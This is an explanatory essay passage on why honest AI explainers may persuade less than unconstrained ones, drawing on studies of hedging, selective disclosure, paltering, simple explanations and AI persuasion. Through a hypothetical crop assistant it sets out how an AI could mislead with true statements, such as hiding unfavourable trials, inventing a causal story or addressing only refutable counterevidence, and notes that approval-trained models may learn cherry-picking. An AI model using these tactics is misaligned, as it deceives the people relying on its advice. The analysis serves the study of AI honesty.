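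If well-matched hedges help and random ones only lower trust, then how much hedging hurts an explanation depends on which claims are hedged. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. In each game, a person described a puzzle piece to an AI, which then chose a piece and placed it where the person could not see. The 210 participants read the conversation up to one of the AI's replies and said whether they would accept the move or step in. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time, so participants had good reason to step in often.

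Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

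The precise description already helped a lot without expressing any doubt, because it let people compare the piece the AI had chosen with the one they had asked for. The researchers, who knew the right answers, then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. On those moves, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. On the right moves, none of which carried a hedge, acceptance went from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. People given these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

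This is the best evidence that admitting doubt about one claim need not damage a speaker's other claims. If hedges made an AI seem generally incompetent, acceptance of the unhedged right moves should have fallen sharply. The result is much weaker evidence that honesty barely reduces persuasion. The researchers could hedge only the errors because they knew which moves were wrong, but an AI that could identify a wrong move would have made a different one. A calibrated explainer's hedges can't all fall on errors. When the crop assistant gives 69% confidence, its recommendation is right in about 69 of every 100 such cases, so most of those hedges fall on correct recommendations.

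The version with the AI's own uncertainty is closer to that situation. Here a hedge appeared whenever the AI spread its belief over many possible pieces, which happened on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right moves and from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong ones. Neither the fall on the wrong moves nor the overall fall on right moves was statistically significant, and Poelitz and colleagues present the figure for the 13 hedged right moves only as a description. But people were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with these hedges than with the perfectly placed ones. Part of the reason was that the AI's uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance on the moves in this study.

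Hedging a correct claim therefore seems to make people a good deal less likely to accept it, while hedging elsewhere has little effect. An explainer can reduce this effect by learning to tell its strong claims from its weak ones. An assistant that says 69% in every case never wins the farmer's approval, but one that can sort the same cases into some at 95% and others at 50% wins approval for the 95% cases and is no less calibrated.

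AI models are still bad at matching their hedges to their errors, at least in their ordinary wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers (17% to 39%, depending on the model) and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge told a listener something, but its absence was little reassurance. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more time to think.

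Only about 2% of the wrong answers in this study used emphatic words like "definitely". Most were plain statements, which may be enough to mislead people. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. An explainer can get past the ceiling without claiming 90% confidence if it can leave its confidence unstated and let the listener assume it is high.

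Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. They relied on emphatic answers about 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. In a separate test, GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions and expressed how confident it was, and about 15% of its emphatic answers were wrong. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but this did not protect users from overreliance, because people were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Where hedging is common, a hedge may reduce listeners' trust less because it gives them less information about the speaker's uncertainty.

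Instructions can improve a model's hedging. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) found that leading models of the time never hedged unless told to, even on questions where repeated attempts gave contradictory answers. When they were told to hedge, their hedging was only weakly related to how inconsistent their answers were. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) also found that most models, including GPT-5, hedged unreliably by default, but instructions worked better in its tests. On one set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-235B's wording separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (51%). An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised this to 70%, and fine-tuning improved a smaller model's hedging as well. Developers' training may not preserve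 such hedges, since reward models may penalise them.

### When errors come to light

Overclaiming may damage a speaker's credibility more than admitting doubt does, once the listener finds out which claims were wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007) tested this with mock jurors in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. At first, a witness who was sure of everything seemed more credible than one who admitted doubt about some details. The jurors then learned that each witness had been wrong about a minor detail. The witness who had been sure of that detail lost credibility, and the one who had expressed doubt about it now seemed more credible.

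How people express overconfidence also matters. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues again found that overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious ones. Once observers learned how they had actually performed, those who had put their confidence into words fared worse than the cautious people, but those who had conveyed it only through their manner still fared better. An AI that gives a plain answer without stating its confidence may avoid blame in the same way, because nobody can point to a false claim of certainty.

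A single error is enough to expose a false claim of certainty. An exaggerated probability takes longer to expose, because a claim of 90% allows for some errors. Suppose the crop assistant claims 90% in ten cases where its evidence supports only 69%. On average, about three of its recommendations will be wrong, instead of the one that 90% implies. The farmer might then suspect exaggeration but couldn't be sure, because an assistant that was right to say 90% would still make three or more errors in ten about 7% of the time. The exaggeration could also go unnoticed, since an assistant that is right 69% of the time has about a one in seven chance of making no more than one error in ten.

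We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how long the farmer should keep approving. Suppose the farmer starts out thinking that one assistant in ten overclaims like this, while the rest are right 90% of the time when they say 90%. Each wrong recommendation multiplies the odds that this assistant is an overclaimer by 0.31/0.10, or about 3.1. Each right one multiplies them by 0.69/0.90, or about 0.77. After ten cases with three errors, the odds have risen from 1:9 to about 1:2. When the assistant says 90%, the farmer should then put the chance that it is right at about 83%, and still approve. At about the same error rate, that figure falls just below 80%, and the farmer should stop approving, after thirteen cases with four errors, which would take thirteen years at one such decision a year.

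People can learn to correct for overconfidence when feedback is plentiful. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. They told people the truth immediately after each of 50 rounds. For one group, the AI was overconfident, typically stating about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. This group accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

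The task was easier than the farmer's in an important way, because the AI's confidence, though too high throughout, was still much higher for right answers than for wrong ones. People could therefore learn to treat anything below about 75% as a likely error. If an assistant says 90% every time, its listener can't use that number to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, and can only trust all of them less. In a version where higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to adapt. Li and Steyvers expect that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder in general.

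It's also doubtful that overconfidence made people less willing to accept the AI's answers in the long run in this experiment. Another group saw an AI whose confidence had not been shifted upward. Judging by the published error rates, people accepted about 67% of the overconfident AI's answers and 60% of the other AI's in the first ten rounds. In the last ten rounds, the figures were about 56% and 54%. Feedback removed most of the overconfident AI's advantage, but people did not go on to punish it as the mock jurors punished the overconfident witness. Perhaps they thought the AI's confidence was simply set too high, whereas the jurors saw the witness's overconfidence as a character flaw.

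So an honest explainer can regain persuasiveness only if the listener sees a fair number of outcomes from that same explainer and remembers how confident it was each time. Around a dozen cases would be enough for the farmer in the calculation above, and most people in the experiment needed no more than 50 with instant feedback. Even then, the honest assistant regains only the persuasiveness it lost through wording. A long record can convince the farmer that its 69% means 69% and that its 84% is worth acting on, but 69% is still below the threshold. In that case, the farmer prefers the overclaiming assistant until its errors add up, and then approves of neither. Raters who never learn which answers were wrong can't use a track record to judge either assistant.

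## How can an explainer mislead with true statements alone?

The crop assistant could also win the farmer's approval without stating any confidence or inventing any results. Six of its trials favoured the new treatment and four favoured the old one, and it could show the farmer only the six. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a farmer who assumes there were no other trials reaches odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The full record supports only 69%. The farmer approves above 80%, and so would switch treatments after seeing the six trials but not after seeing all ten.

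Selective evidence is true evidence that an explainer chooses because it favours one conclusion, while leaving out the rest. It misleads a farmer who doesn't consider what is missing. A farmer who knows that there were ten trials, and assumes that the other four went against the new treatment, calculates odds of 1.5² and is back at 69%. But if the four results had been lost for reasons unrelated to what they showed, the farmer could infer nothing from their absence, and 92% would be correct.

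How sure the farmer should be that the new treatment is better also depends heavily on the number of trials. Six favourable results justify 84% confidence if there were eight trials, but only 50% if there were twelve. If there were twenty, the same six results are strong evidence for the old treatment, and the farmer's confidence in the new one should be only about 4%.

### When silence gives the explainer away

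Under some conditions, an explainer gains nothing by leaving evidence out. Grossman and Milgrom each showed this in 1981, and economists call the result unravelling. In the version that Titova and Zhang describe, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it. Sellers of good products reveal their quality to set themselves apart from sellers of worse ones, which gives sellers of the next-best products the same reason to reveal theirs.

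Suppose the farmer knows that the assistant has ten trials and must either show all ten, in a form the farmer can verify, or say nothing. If every assistant said nothing, the farmer would stay 50% sure that the new treatment is better. An assistant with six or more favourable trials can raise that figure by showing its results, so it does. Only assistants with five or fewer are now silent, so a farmer who hears nothing should be about 31% sure. An assistant with five favourable trials can raise this to 50% by showing its results, so it does too. A farmer who hears nothing should then be only about 21% sure, so an assistant with four favourable trials, which support 31%, also shows its results. This continues until the only assistant with nothing to gain from showing its results is one with no favourable trials.

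An assistant loses nothing by being honest in this situation, because selective assistants end up revealing the same facts. But this argument holds only if the farmer responds to every small change in probability. Titova and Zhang point out that it can fail when the listener only chooses between yes and no, such as when approving or rejecting an answer.

Suppose the farmer needed to be only 75% sure. An assistant with exactly six favourable trials would not win approval by giving its count, but it can truthfully say that "at least six" trials favoured the new treatment. If every assistant with six or more says this, the farmer should be about 79% sure on hearing it, which is enough to approve. Assistants with seven or more have no reason to be more precise, because they already have the farmer's approval. At the farmer's actual threshold of 80%, the vague statement would leave the farmer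 just short of sure enough to approve.

### When the listener doesn't know what there is to hide

Unravelling also fails if the explainer might have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. In Dye's 1985 model of this situation, which Jiang summarises in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, explainers with bad news can pretend to have no evidence.

Suppose that half of all assistants have ten trials and half have none. Those with five or more favourable trials show them, and the rest stay silent. When an assistant is silent, the farmer can't tell whether it has bad results or none, and should be about 42% sure that the new treatment is better. This greatly helps an assistant whose ten trials all went against the new treatment, since its full results would leave the farmer less than 2% sure. An honest assistant with no trials is worse off, because its silence now lowers the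 farmer's belief from 50% to 42%.

The same thing happens if the farmer knows that the assistant has evidence but not how much. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to have six trials or ten, and the farmer knows that it shows only favourable ones. A farmer who sees six favourable trials should then be about 72% sure. If the assistant ran ten trials and six were favourable, the uncertainty raises the farmer's confidence by 3 percentage points. If it ran only six and all were favourable, the uncertainty lowers the farmer's confidence by 20 points, because the assistant can't prove that there were no others.

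The selective assistant's gains here are small, but they grow when there is more data to discard. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) works out the best strategy for an explainer with a very large dataset whose size the listener doesn't know. The explainer picks a better state of the world than the true one and drops observations until the remainder looks like a complete dataset from that state.

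For example, suppose that the new treatment is worse and that the assistant has 2,250 trials. About 40% of them, or 900, favour the new treatment anyway. The assistant discards 750 of the 1,350 unfavourable trials and shows the farmer the remaining 1,500, of which 60% are favourable, as they would be if the new treatment were better. The assistant had to start with 1.5 times as much data as it showed, because a favourable result is 1.5 times as likely when the new treatment is better. Gao calls this ratio the distinguishability factor. The higher it is, the more data an imitator has to discard.

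How much this deceives a rational farmer depends on how many trials the farmer thinks an assistant could have. Suppose the number can be anything up to 3,000, with numbers near 1,500 the most likely and numbers near either end rare. Gao's formulas for such a case give these results when 60% of the trials on display are favourable:

| Trials the assistant shows | Farmer's belief that the new treatment is better |
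|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 31% |
| 1,500 | 57% |
| More than 2,000 | 100% |

If an assistant reports more than 2,000 trials, the farmer can be sure the treatment is better, because an imitator would have needed more than 3,000 to begin with. A report of fewer than 1,000 trials leaves the farmer less confident than the initial 50%, because more of the assistants in this range have discarded a third of their data than have reported all of it. An honest assistant with 900 trials of a treatment that really is better therefore leaves the farmer only 31% confident, although that much data would make the farmer almost certain if it were known to be complete. In Gao's model, selective disclosure never helps truthful explainers and often hurts those with little data. It benefits explainers with a lot of data and a bad case.

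The farmer can't detect the omission from the results, because they look just like an honest dataset. Gao notes that an observer needs some idea of how much data there should be. A person who rates an AI's summary of a long article from three quotations may not know how many to expect, and a model trained on approval can learn to cherry-pick its quotations.

If the listener knows how much the explainer could have found, the problem largely disappears. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows this for an explainer who can secretly run extra experiments. If the listener knows the maximum number, the explainer can run that many and publish them all, even if they are uninformative, to prove that it is hiding nothing. Clinical trial registers serve a similar purpose, but they depend on companies reporting what they find. Dai and colleagues cite a study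 which found that only about 41% of trials required to submit results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

### Do people think about what is missing?

All of these calculations assume a listener who considers the missing evidence. Many people don't, even when they know exactly how the selection works. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested this at the University of Bonn using a task with a definite right answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to reach three.

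In one round, a typical participant first saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The average of these four numbers is 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. The 74 people in this group gave an average estimate of 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 they would reach by ignoring the missing numbers. A control group of 38 people saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average estimate was 109.8.

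The halfway figure is misleading about individuals. About half of the participants used a consistent rule, and 87% of those either fully corrected for the missing numbers or fully ignored them. In the farmer example, this suggests that selective evidence would leave some farmers at 69% and others at 92%, with few in between. The average belief might be close to the 80% threshold, but the assistant would still get approval from every farmer at 92%.

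Most of the people who made the mistake were probably capable of avoiding it. When Enke asked what the average of several numbers would be if all of them were below 100, or all above it, almost 80% answered correctly. The missing numbers didn't come to mind. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average error by about 40% and the median error by 80%. Making the displayed numbers more complicated increased errors, even when every missing number was 70 and so no harder to work out. Detailed figures in an explanation may therefore make listeners less likely to notice what it omits.

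Practice helped less than the hint. Another group first did six practice tasks and learned the correct answer after each round, but its members still neglected the missing numbers as much as anyone else.

People had no reason to be suspicious of Enke's computer, because it had nothing to gain from what they believed. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied a game in which one player had private information and could either disclose it to another player or stay silent. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. According to the unravelling argument, the other players should have treated silence as the worst news, but many were not sceptical enough unless they had repeated feedback. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and those who expected the other players to be more trusting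 withheld more.

So an explainer can gain by leaving out evidence even when listeners know it has something to disclose. A rater who judges many explanations but never sees what was left out gets neither Enke's hint nor the repeated feedback in Jin and colleagues' game.

### How victims judge paltering

Leaving out unfavourable trials is one way to palter, or mislead someone with true statements. Another is to answer a question with a true statement about something else. Rogers and colleagues compared this kind of paltering with lying and telling the truth in face-to-face negotiations. They recruited 80 students to sell an imaginary piece of land, which was worth $36–44 million for housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Each student negotiated with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers and planned to develop the land commercially. The researchers paid the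 students more for a higher price and prompted them to ask about the buyer's plans.

Some buyers told the truth, and others falsely said they would build housing. The palterers talked about their past, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and what they thought the buyer would do with the land. After learning the buyer's real plans, they rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

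| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who expected commercial use | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

Comparing the palter with the lie is a version of the freedom comparison, since both argue for the same false conclusion and differ only in whether their statements are true. The two did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, on price, belief or honesty rating. With so few participants, lying could still have a modest advantage, but the palterers clearly managed to deceive people using true statements. An instruction to make only accurate claims, which researchers have given to some AI persuaders, would forbid the lie in this experiment but not the palter. Comparing the palter with the truth is less useful for judging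 how much honesty reduces persuasion, because the honest buyers were conveying a different conclusion.

Before the students learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their willingness to negotiate with the same buyer again fell by about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale for both palterers and liars, and hardly changed for honest buyers. Rogers and colleagues found the same pattern in an online version with 155 people. Participants rated palterers and liars as almost equally unethical and were almost equally willing to deal with them again.

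People who palter judge it less harshly. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems, they could admit the faults or give one misleading answer. For some, the misleading answer was a lie with an 80% chance of a sale, and 55% chose it. For others, it was a true statement about how smoothly the car drove, with only a 60% chance of a sale, and 71% chose it. The group offered the true statement rated it much more ethical than the other group rated the lie. Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied. About a third considered their paltering honest.

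There is reason to be careful with the executive survey. One of the five co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled the data for this paper, three of the other four co-authors say that she helped collect data only for that survey. The fourth says he doesn't know. The experiments on negotiation and car sales don't rely on the survey.

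Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, carries much the same penalty as lying, but only if the victim finds out. People who rate answers for training seldom find out.

### Can balance persuade?

An explanation that mentions nothing unfavourable can look suspicious, so an honest explainer might hope to gain by presenting both sides. Jiang's model shows why even a self-interested explainer may disclose some bad news. A new hedge fund trades privately for a while before taking outside money, then publishes its recent returns. The manager chooses how far back the record goes, and investors don't know when trading began. If investors take the record at face value, all that matters is how many more good weeks than bad ones it contains. Some managers include extra bad weeks by starting the record earlier than the point that makes this lead largest, even though that point would seem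 to be the best place to start.

Managers publish some bad weeks they could have hidden because of what investors would infer from an empty record. If every fund with more bad weeks than good published nothing, investors would think very badly of funds that published nothing, and a fund with only slightly more bad weeks than good could do better by publishing everything. So different managers publish different records, including some that look worse than necessary. The extra bad weeks don't make investors any more confident than the best-looking record would. Jiang also describes a model by Dziuda in which explainers who would rather hide bad evidence include some of it to pass for honest ones.

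O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis combined persuasion experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also raise opposing arguments. Two-sided messages persuaded more than one-sided ones when they refuted the opposing arguments, but less when they only mentioned them.

The outcome therefore depends on what the assistant can say about the four unfavourable trials. Suppose that floods ruined two of them and made their results meaningless. An honest assistant can report all ten trials and explain about the floods. This leaves six sound trials against two, which supports odds of 1.5⁴, or a probability of about 84%, and the farmer approves. Discussing the unfavourable trials helps the honest assistant persuade the farmer, who ends up with an accurate belief.

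If all four trials were sound, the assistant can report them but can't honestly refute them. Reporting them without refuting them makes a two-sided message of the kind that O'Keefe found less persuasive than a one-sided one. The farmer is right to be 69% sure instead of 92%, because four sound trials went against the new treatment. Better wording might make the assistant seem more trustworthy, but it shouldn't remove that difference.

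An unconstrained assistant can get the benefits of seeming balanced whatever the trials showed. It can invent a flood, or, if floods really did ruin two of the four trials, it can describe those two, explain why they don't count, and leave out the two sound ones. In the second case, it has said nothing false, it appears to have addressed the opposing evidence, and the farmer is 92% sure. This would work especially well on a listener who takes discussion of opposing evidence as a sign of honesty.

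An honest explainer with counterevidence it can't refute may do best to make omissions easier to notice. The assistant could tell the farmer that there were ten trials and that anyone who presents fewer should account for the rest. This doesn't raise its own 69%, but it can lower a selective rival's 92% to the same level among farmers who act on the advice. A rater who compares the two answers might notice the omission without the advice, because the honest answer lists four trials that the selective one leaves out. A reward model can't make that comparison because it scores each answer separately.

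## Why do invented details and simple stories convince?

Suppose the farmer has seen all ten trials and asks the assistant why the new treatment lost four of them. The honest but dull answer is that the losses need no special cause, because even the better treatment loses four trials in ten on average. The farmer should stay 69% sure that the new treatment is better. An unconstrained assistant can say instead that the four losing fields had heavy clay, which stops the new treatment from working, and that the farmer's own land is sandy. A farmer who believes this will ignore the four losses, count only the six wins, and become 92% sure, the same as if the assistant had hidden the losses.

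The clay story explains four events with one cause and a mechanism. It is specific, and the farmer may already have suspected clay. An honest assistant could tell the same story if it were true, but it can only give an explanation that the facts support, and here they support none.

### One cause or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested how strongly university students prefer simple explanations. The students read about an alien with two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease that causes both or by two other diseases that cause one each. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. This was reasonable, since having one disease is usually more likely than having two at once.

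Lombrozo then told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 7% of aliens have the single disease and 67% have the pair, so the pair is ten times as likely. Yet 7 of the 18 students who saw these numbers chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, students did respond to the numbers, but as a group they chose as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other. In the crop example, an assistant would need three or four extra favourable trials to multiply the odds by that much.

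The preference mostly disappeared when students didn't have to work out the probabilities. In a version where the pair of diseases was 1.5 times as likely as the single disease, 61% chose the single disease. When Lombrozo also told students how many aliens had both diseases in the pair, only 17% did. So people seem to rely on simplicity when they don't know how likely each explanation is, and an honest explainer can sometimes overcome this by giving the numbers. The assistant could tell the farmer how often a better treatment loses four or more trials.

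A simple explanation may also distort how people remember the evidence. In another experiment, students saw the aliens' test results one screen at a time, with no totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair put it at 8%. The true figure was about 7%. This gap did not appear when the single disease was a sensible choice, so Lombrozo concludes that choosing the explanation probably distorted the estimates, rather than the reverse.

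People don't always prefer fewer causes, though. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019) reports that among 544 adults the preference was strong, modest or reversed, depending on how the causes and effects were connected. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, gave more causes or added an empty label. An explainer that isn't bound by honesty can therefore choose whichever form suits the listener, while an honest one has to report as many causes as it believes there are.

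### Details that make a story less likely

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable. "Clay caused the losses" can't be more likely than "something in the soil caused the losses", because clay is part of the soil. But people often judge the detailed version more likely. Lombrozo describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983) in which one group estimated the probability that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, and another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. Each group saw only one forecast, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, so nobody could have taken the plain one to mean a break without an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

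Tversky and Kahneman also described a woman called Linda in a way that suggested she was a feminist. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The researchers then gave 58 students an argument for each answer. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda is more like a feminist than a bank teller. Only the first argument is valid, but 65% found the second more convincing. Training helped, since only 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the original mistake when they rated each statement's probability.

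Irrelevant detail can also make a poor explanation seem better. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024) describes the original 2008 experiments, in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people, starting with 81 novices, to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some of each kind also included irrelevant neuroscience. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, the neuroscience raised non-experts' ratings, especially of the bad explanations, although experts thought it made the good ones worse. In related experiments, people who compared two explanations directly could usually pick the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

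Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate the effects of neuroscience text and brain images had largely failed. Many of the failures involve the images. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that did not find the original image effect. The evidence for irrelevant text is better, but added detail can't make every explanation convincing. Danry and colleagues, for instance, found that deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid.

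Scurich and Shniderman's experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the listener already believes. Participants read a newspaper article about an imaginary neuroscience study. They judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their views, but rated the same study poorly when the result contradicted them. Unlike an honest explainer, an unconstrained one can change a result to suit the listener, and raters who favour agreement may teach a model to do so.

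### When an explanation feels clear

A satisfying explanation may also stop the listener from looking for a better one. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that people can't investigate every question fully, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought about one for long enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that they often keep investigating while they are confused and stop once the matter feels clear. This is often sensible, because understanding something usually does make it feel clear, but things can also feel clear to people who don't understand them. Someone who can make an explanation feel clear can therefore get listeners to stop investigating before they find its flaws.

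According to Nguyen, real understanding lets people see how facts connect, sort new cases, come up with explanations and pass them on. Someone who wants to fake the feeling of understanding therefore needs a system of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. Conspiracy theories do so by tracing many events to one hidden cause and by treating critics as part of the plot. Nguyen's other main example is the simple scores that institutions use, such as test results that feed automatically into a university's ratings for "critical thinking". Such scores are easy to combine and cite even if they measure little of value, and they can mislead without anyone intending to.

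Nguyen thinks manipulators have two advantages over sincere explainers. Their system only has to seem right until the listener stops checking, and they can design it to feel clear without worrying about accuracy. The clay story has both advantages. A farmer who accepts it can sort every field into clay or sand and predict how the treatment will do there. The honest answer, that results vary between trials, gives the farmer no way to predict the result in a particular field.

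The evidence supports parts of this argument. Nguyen cites research showing that people are more likely to believe ideas that are familiar or printed in a legible font, and the experiments with aliens and neuroscience show that people can find an explanation satisfying when it is improbable or empty. But none of these experiments tested the central claim, that people stop investigating sooner, which Nguyen presents as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. *The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) develops a different hypothesis, that the experience of clarity can sometimes compel belief. If Nguyen is right, getting the farmer to keep asking questions should make the clay story less convincing, whereas on Nie's account the farmer might keep asking and still believe it.

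Nguyen's argument also applies mainly where the truth is messy and errors stay hidden. If the truth is simple, an honest explainer can make it feel just as clear. People find out that a theory of bridge-building is wrong when the bridges fall down, but they get no such warning about moral questions or science they can't check for themselves. Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that seem too clear and explain too much. That would protect the farmer from the clay story, but it would also make the farmer suspicious of an honest assistant whose explanation is simple and correct.

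### The number of claims

An explainer who is not bound by the truth can also say more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much this matters in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used another model to count and check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its accuracy scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores (a correlation of 0.84).

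Models were most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving models information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only about 0.4 points. Fitting the story to the listener seems to matter less than one might expect from the psychology experiments, at least when the conclusion is fixed and often unwelcome.

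The most persuasive settings also tended to produce a smaller share of accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The instructions to focus on information called for high-quality evidence, and nobody had asked for falsehoods. Training for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers built a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to choose among at least twelve replies at every turn. With open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

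But inaccurate claims did not seem to persuade better than accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues compared all the conditions in their experiments, holding the total number of claims fixed, and found no sign that conditions with a larger number of inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instructions. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that was not statistically significant.

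The fabrication test is a version of the freedom comparison, since the model argued for the same kinds of positions with and without the instruction to make things up. It was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, the test might not have shown it.

Comparing assistants that make the same number of claims also misses one way falsehood could help. Suppose an assistant that checks its facts can make ten claims in a conversation, and one that doesn't can make twenty. If true and false claims persuade equally well, the second assistant persuades more because it makes more claims.

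We can roughly estimate the size of the advantage. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. If each of these moved opinion by 0.3 points, leaving them all out would reduce the effect by about 2 points, so most of the persuasion would remain. The model would still make more than 15 accurate claims, compared with about five in the average condition. This assumes that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion, and that a model could leave out its false claims without also losing true ones that it hadn't had time to check.

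### Slowing the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the importance of volume more directly by comparing AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. The AI replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

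The researchers then made some of the AI models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. This cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models became 4.2 points less persuasive. They were then as persuasive as debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasion. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

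These results fit the idea that claims persuade whether or not they are true, but don't prove it. The limits made replies both shorter and slower, so people talking to the slower AI got fewer words, fewer claims and more time to think. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words. However, the 89% describes averages for 13 groups that differed in many other ways, and it is weak evidence about why any one person changed their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether each claim adds something, whether more claims improve the chance that one will appeal to the listener, or whether people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

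The experiment also provides a weak test of Nguyen's hypothesis. People who talked to the unrestricted AI felt that they had learned more and rated its arguments as stronger, both by about 12 points out of 100. If that feeling ends inquiry, we might expect them to have left sooner, since anyone could leave after two exchanges. But their conversations lasted 6.5 exchanges on average, compared with 6.4 for the restricted AI. However, people may stay in a paid conversation after they stop questioning what they hear.

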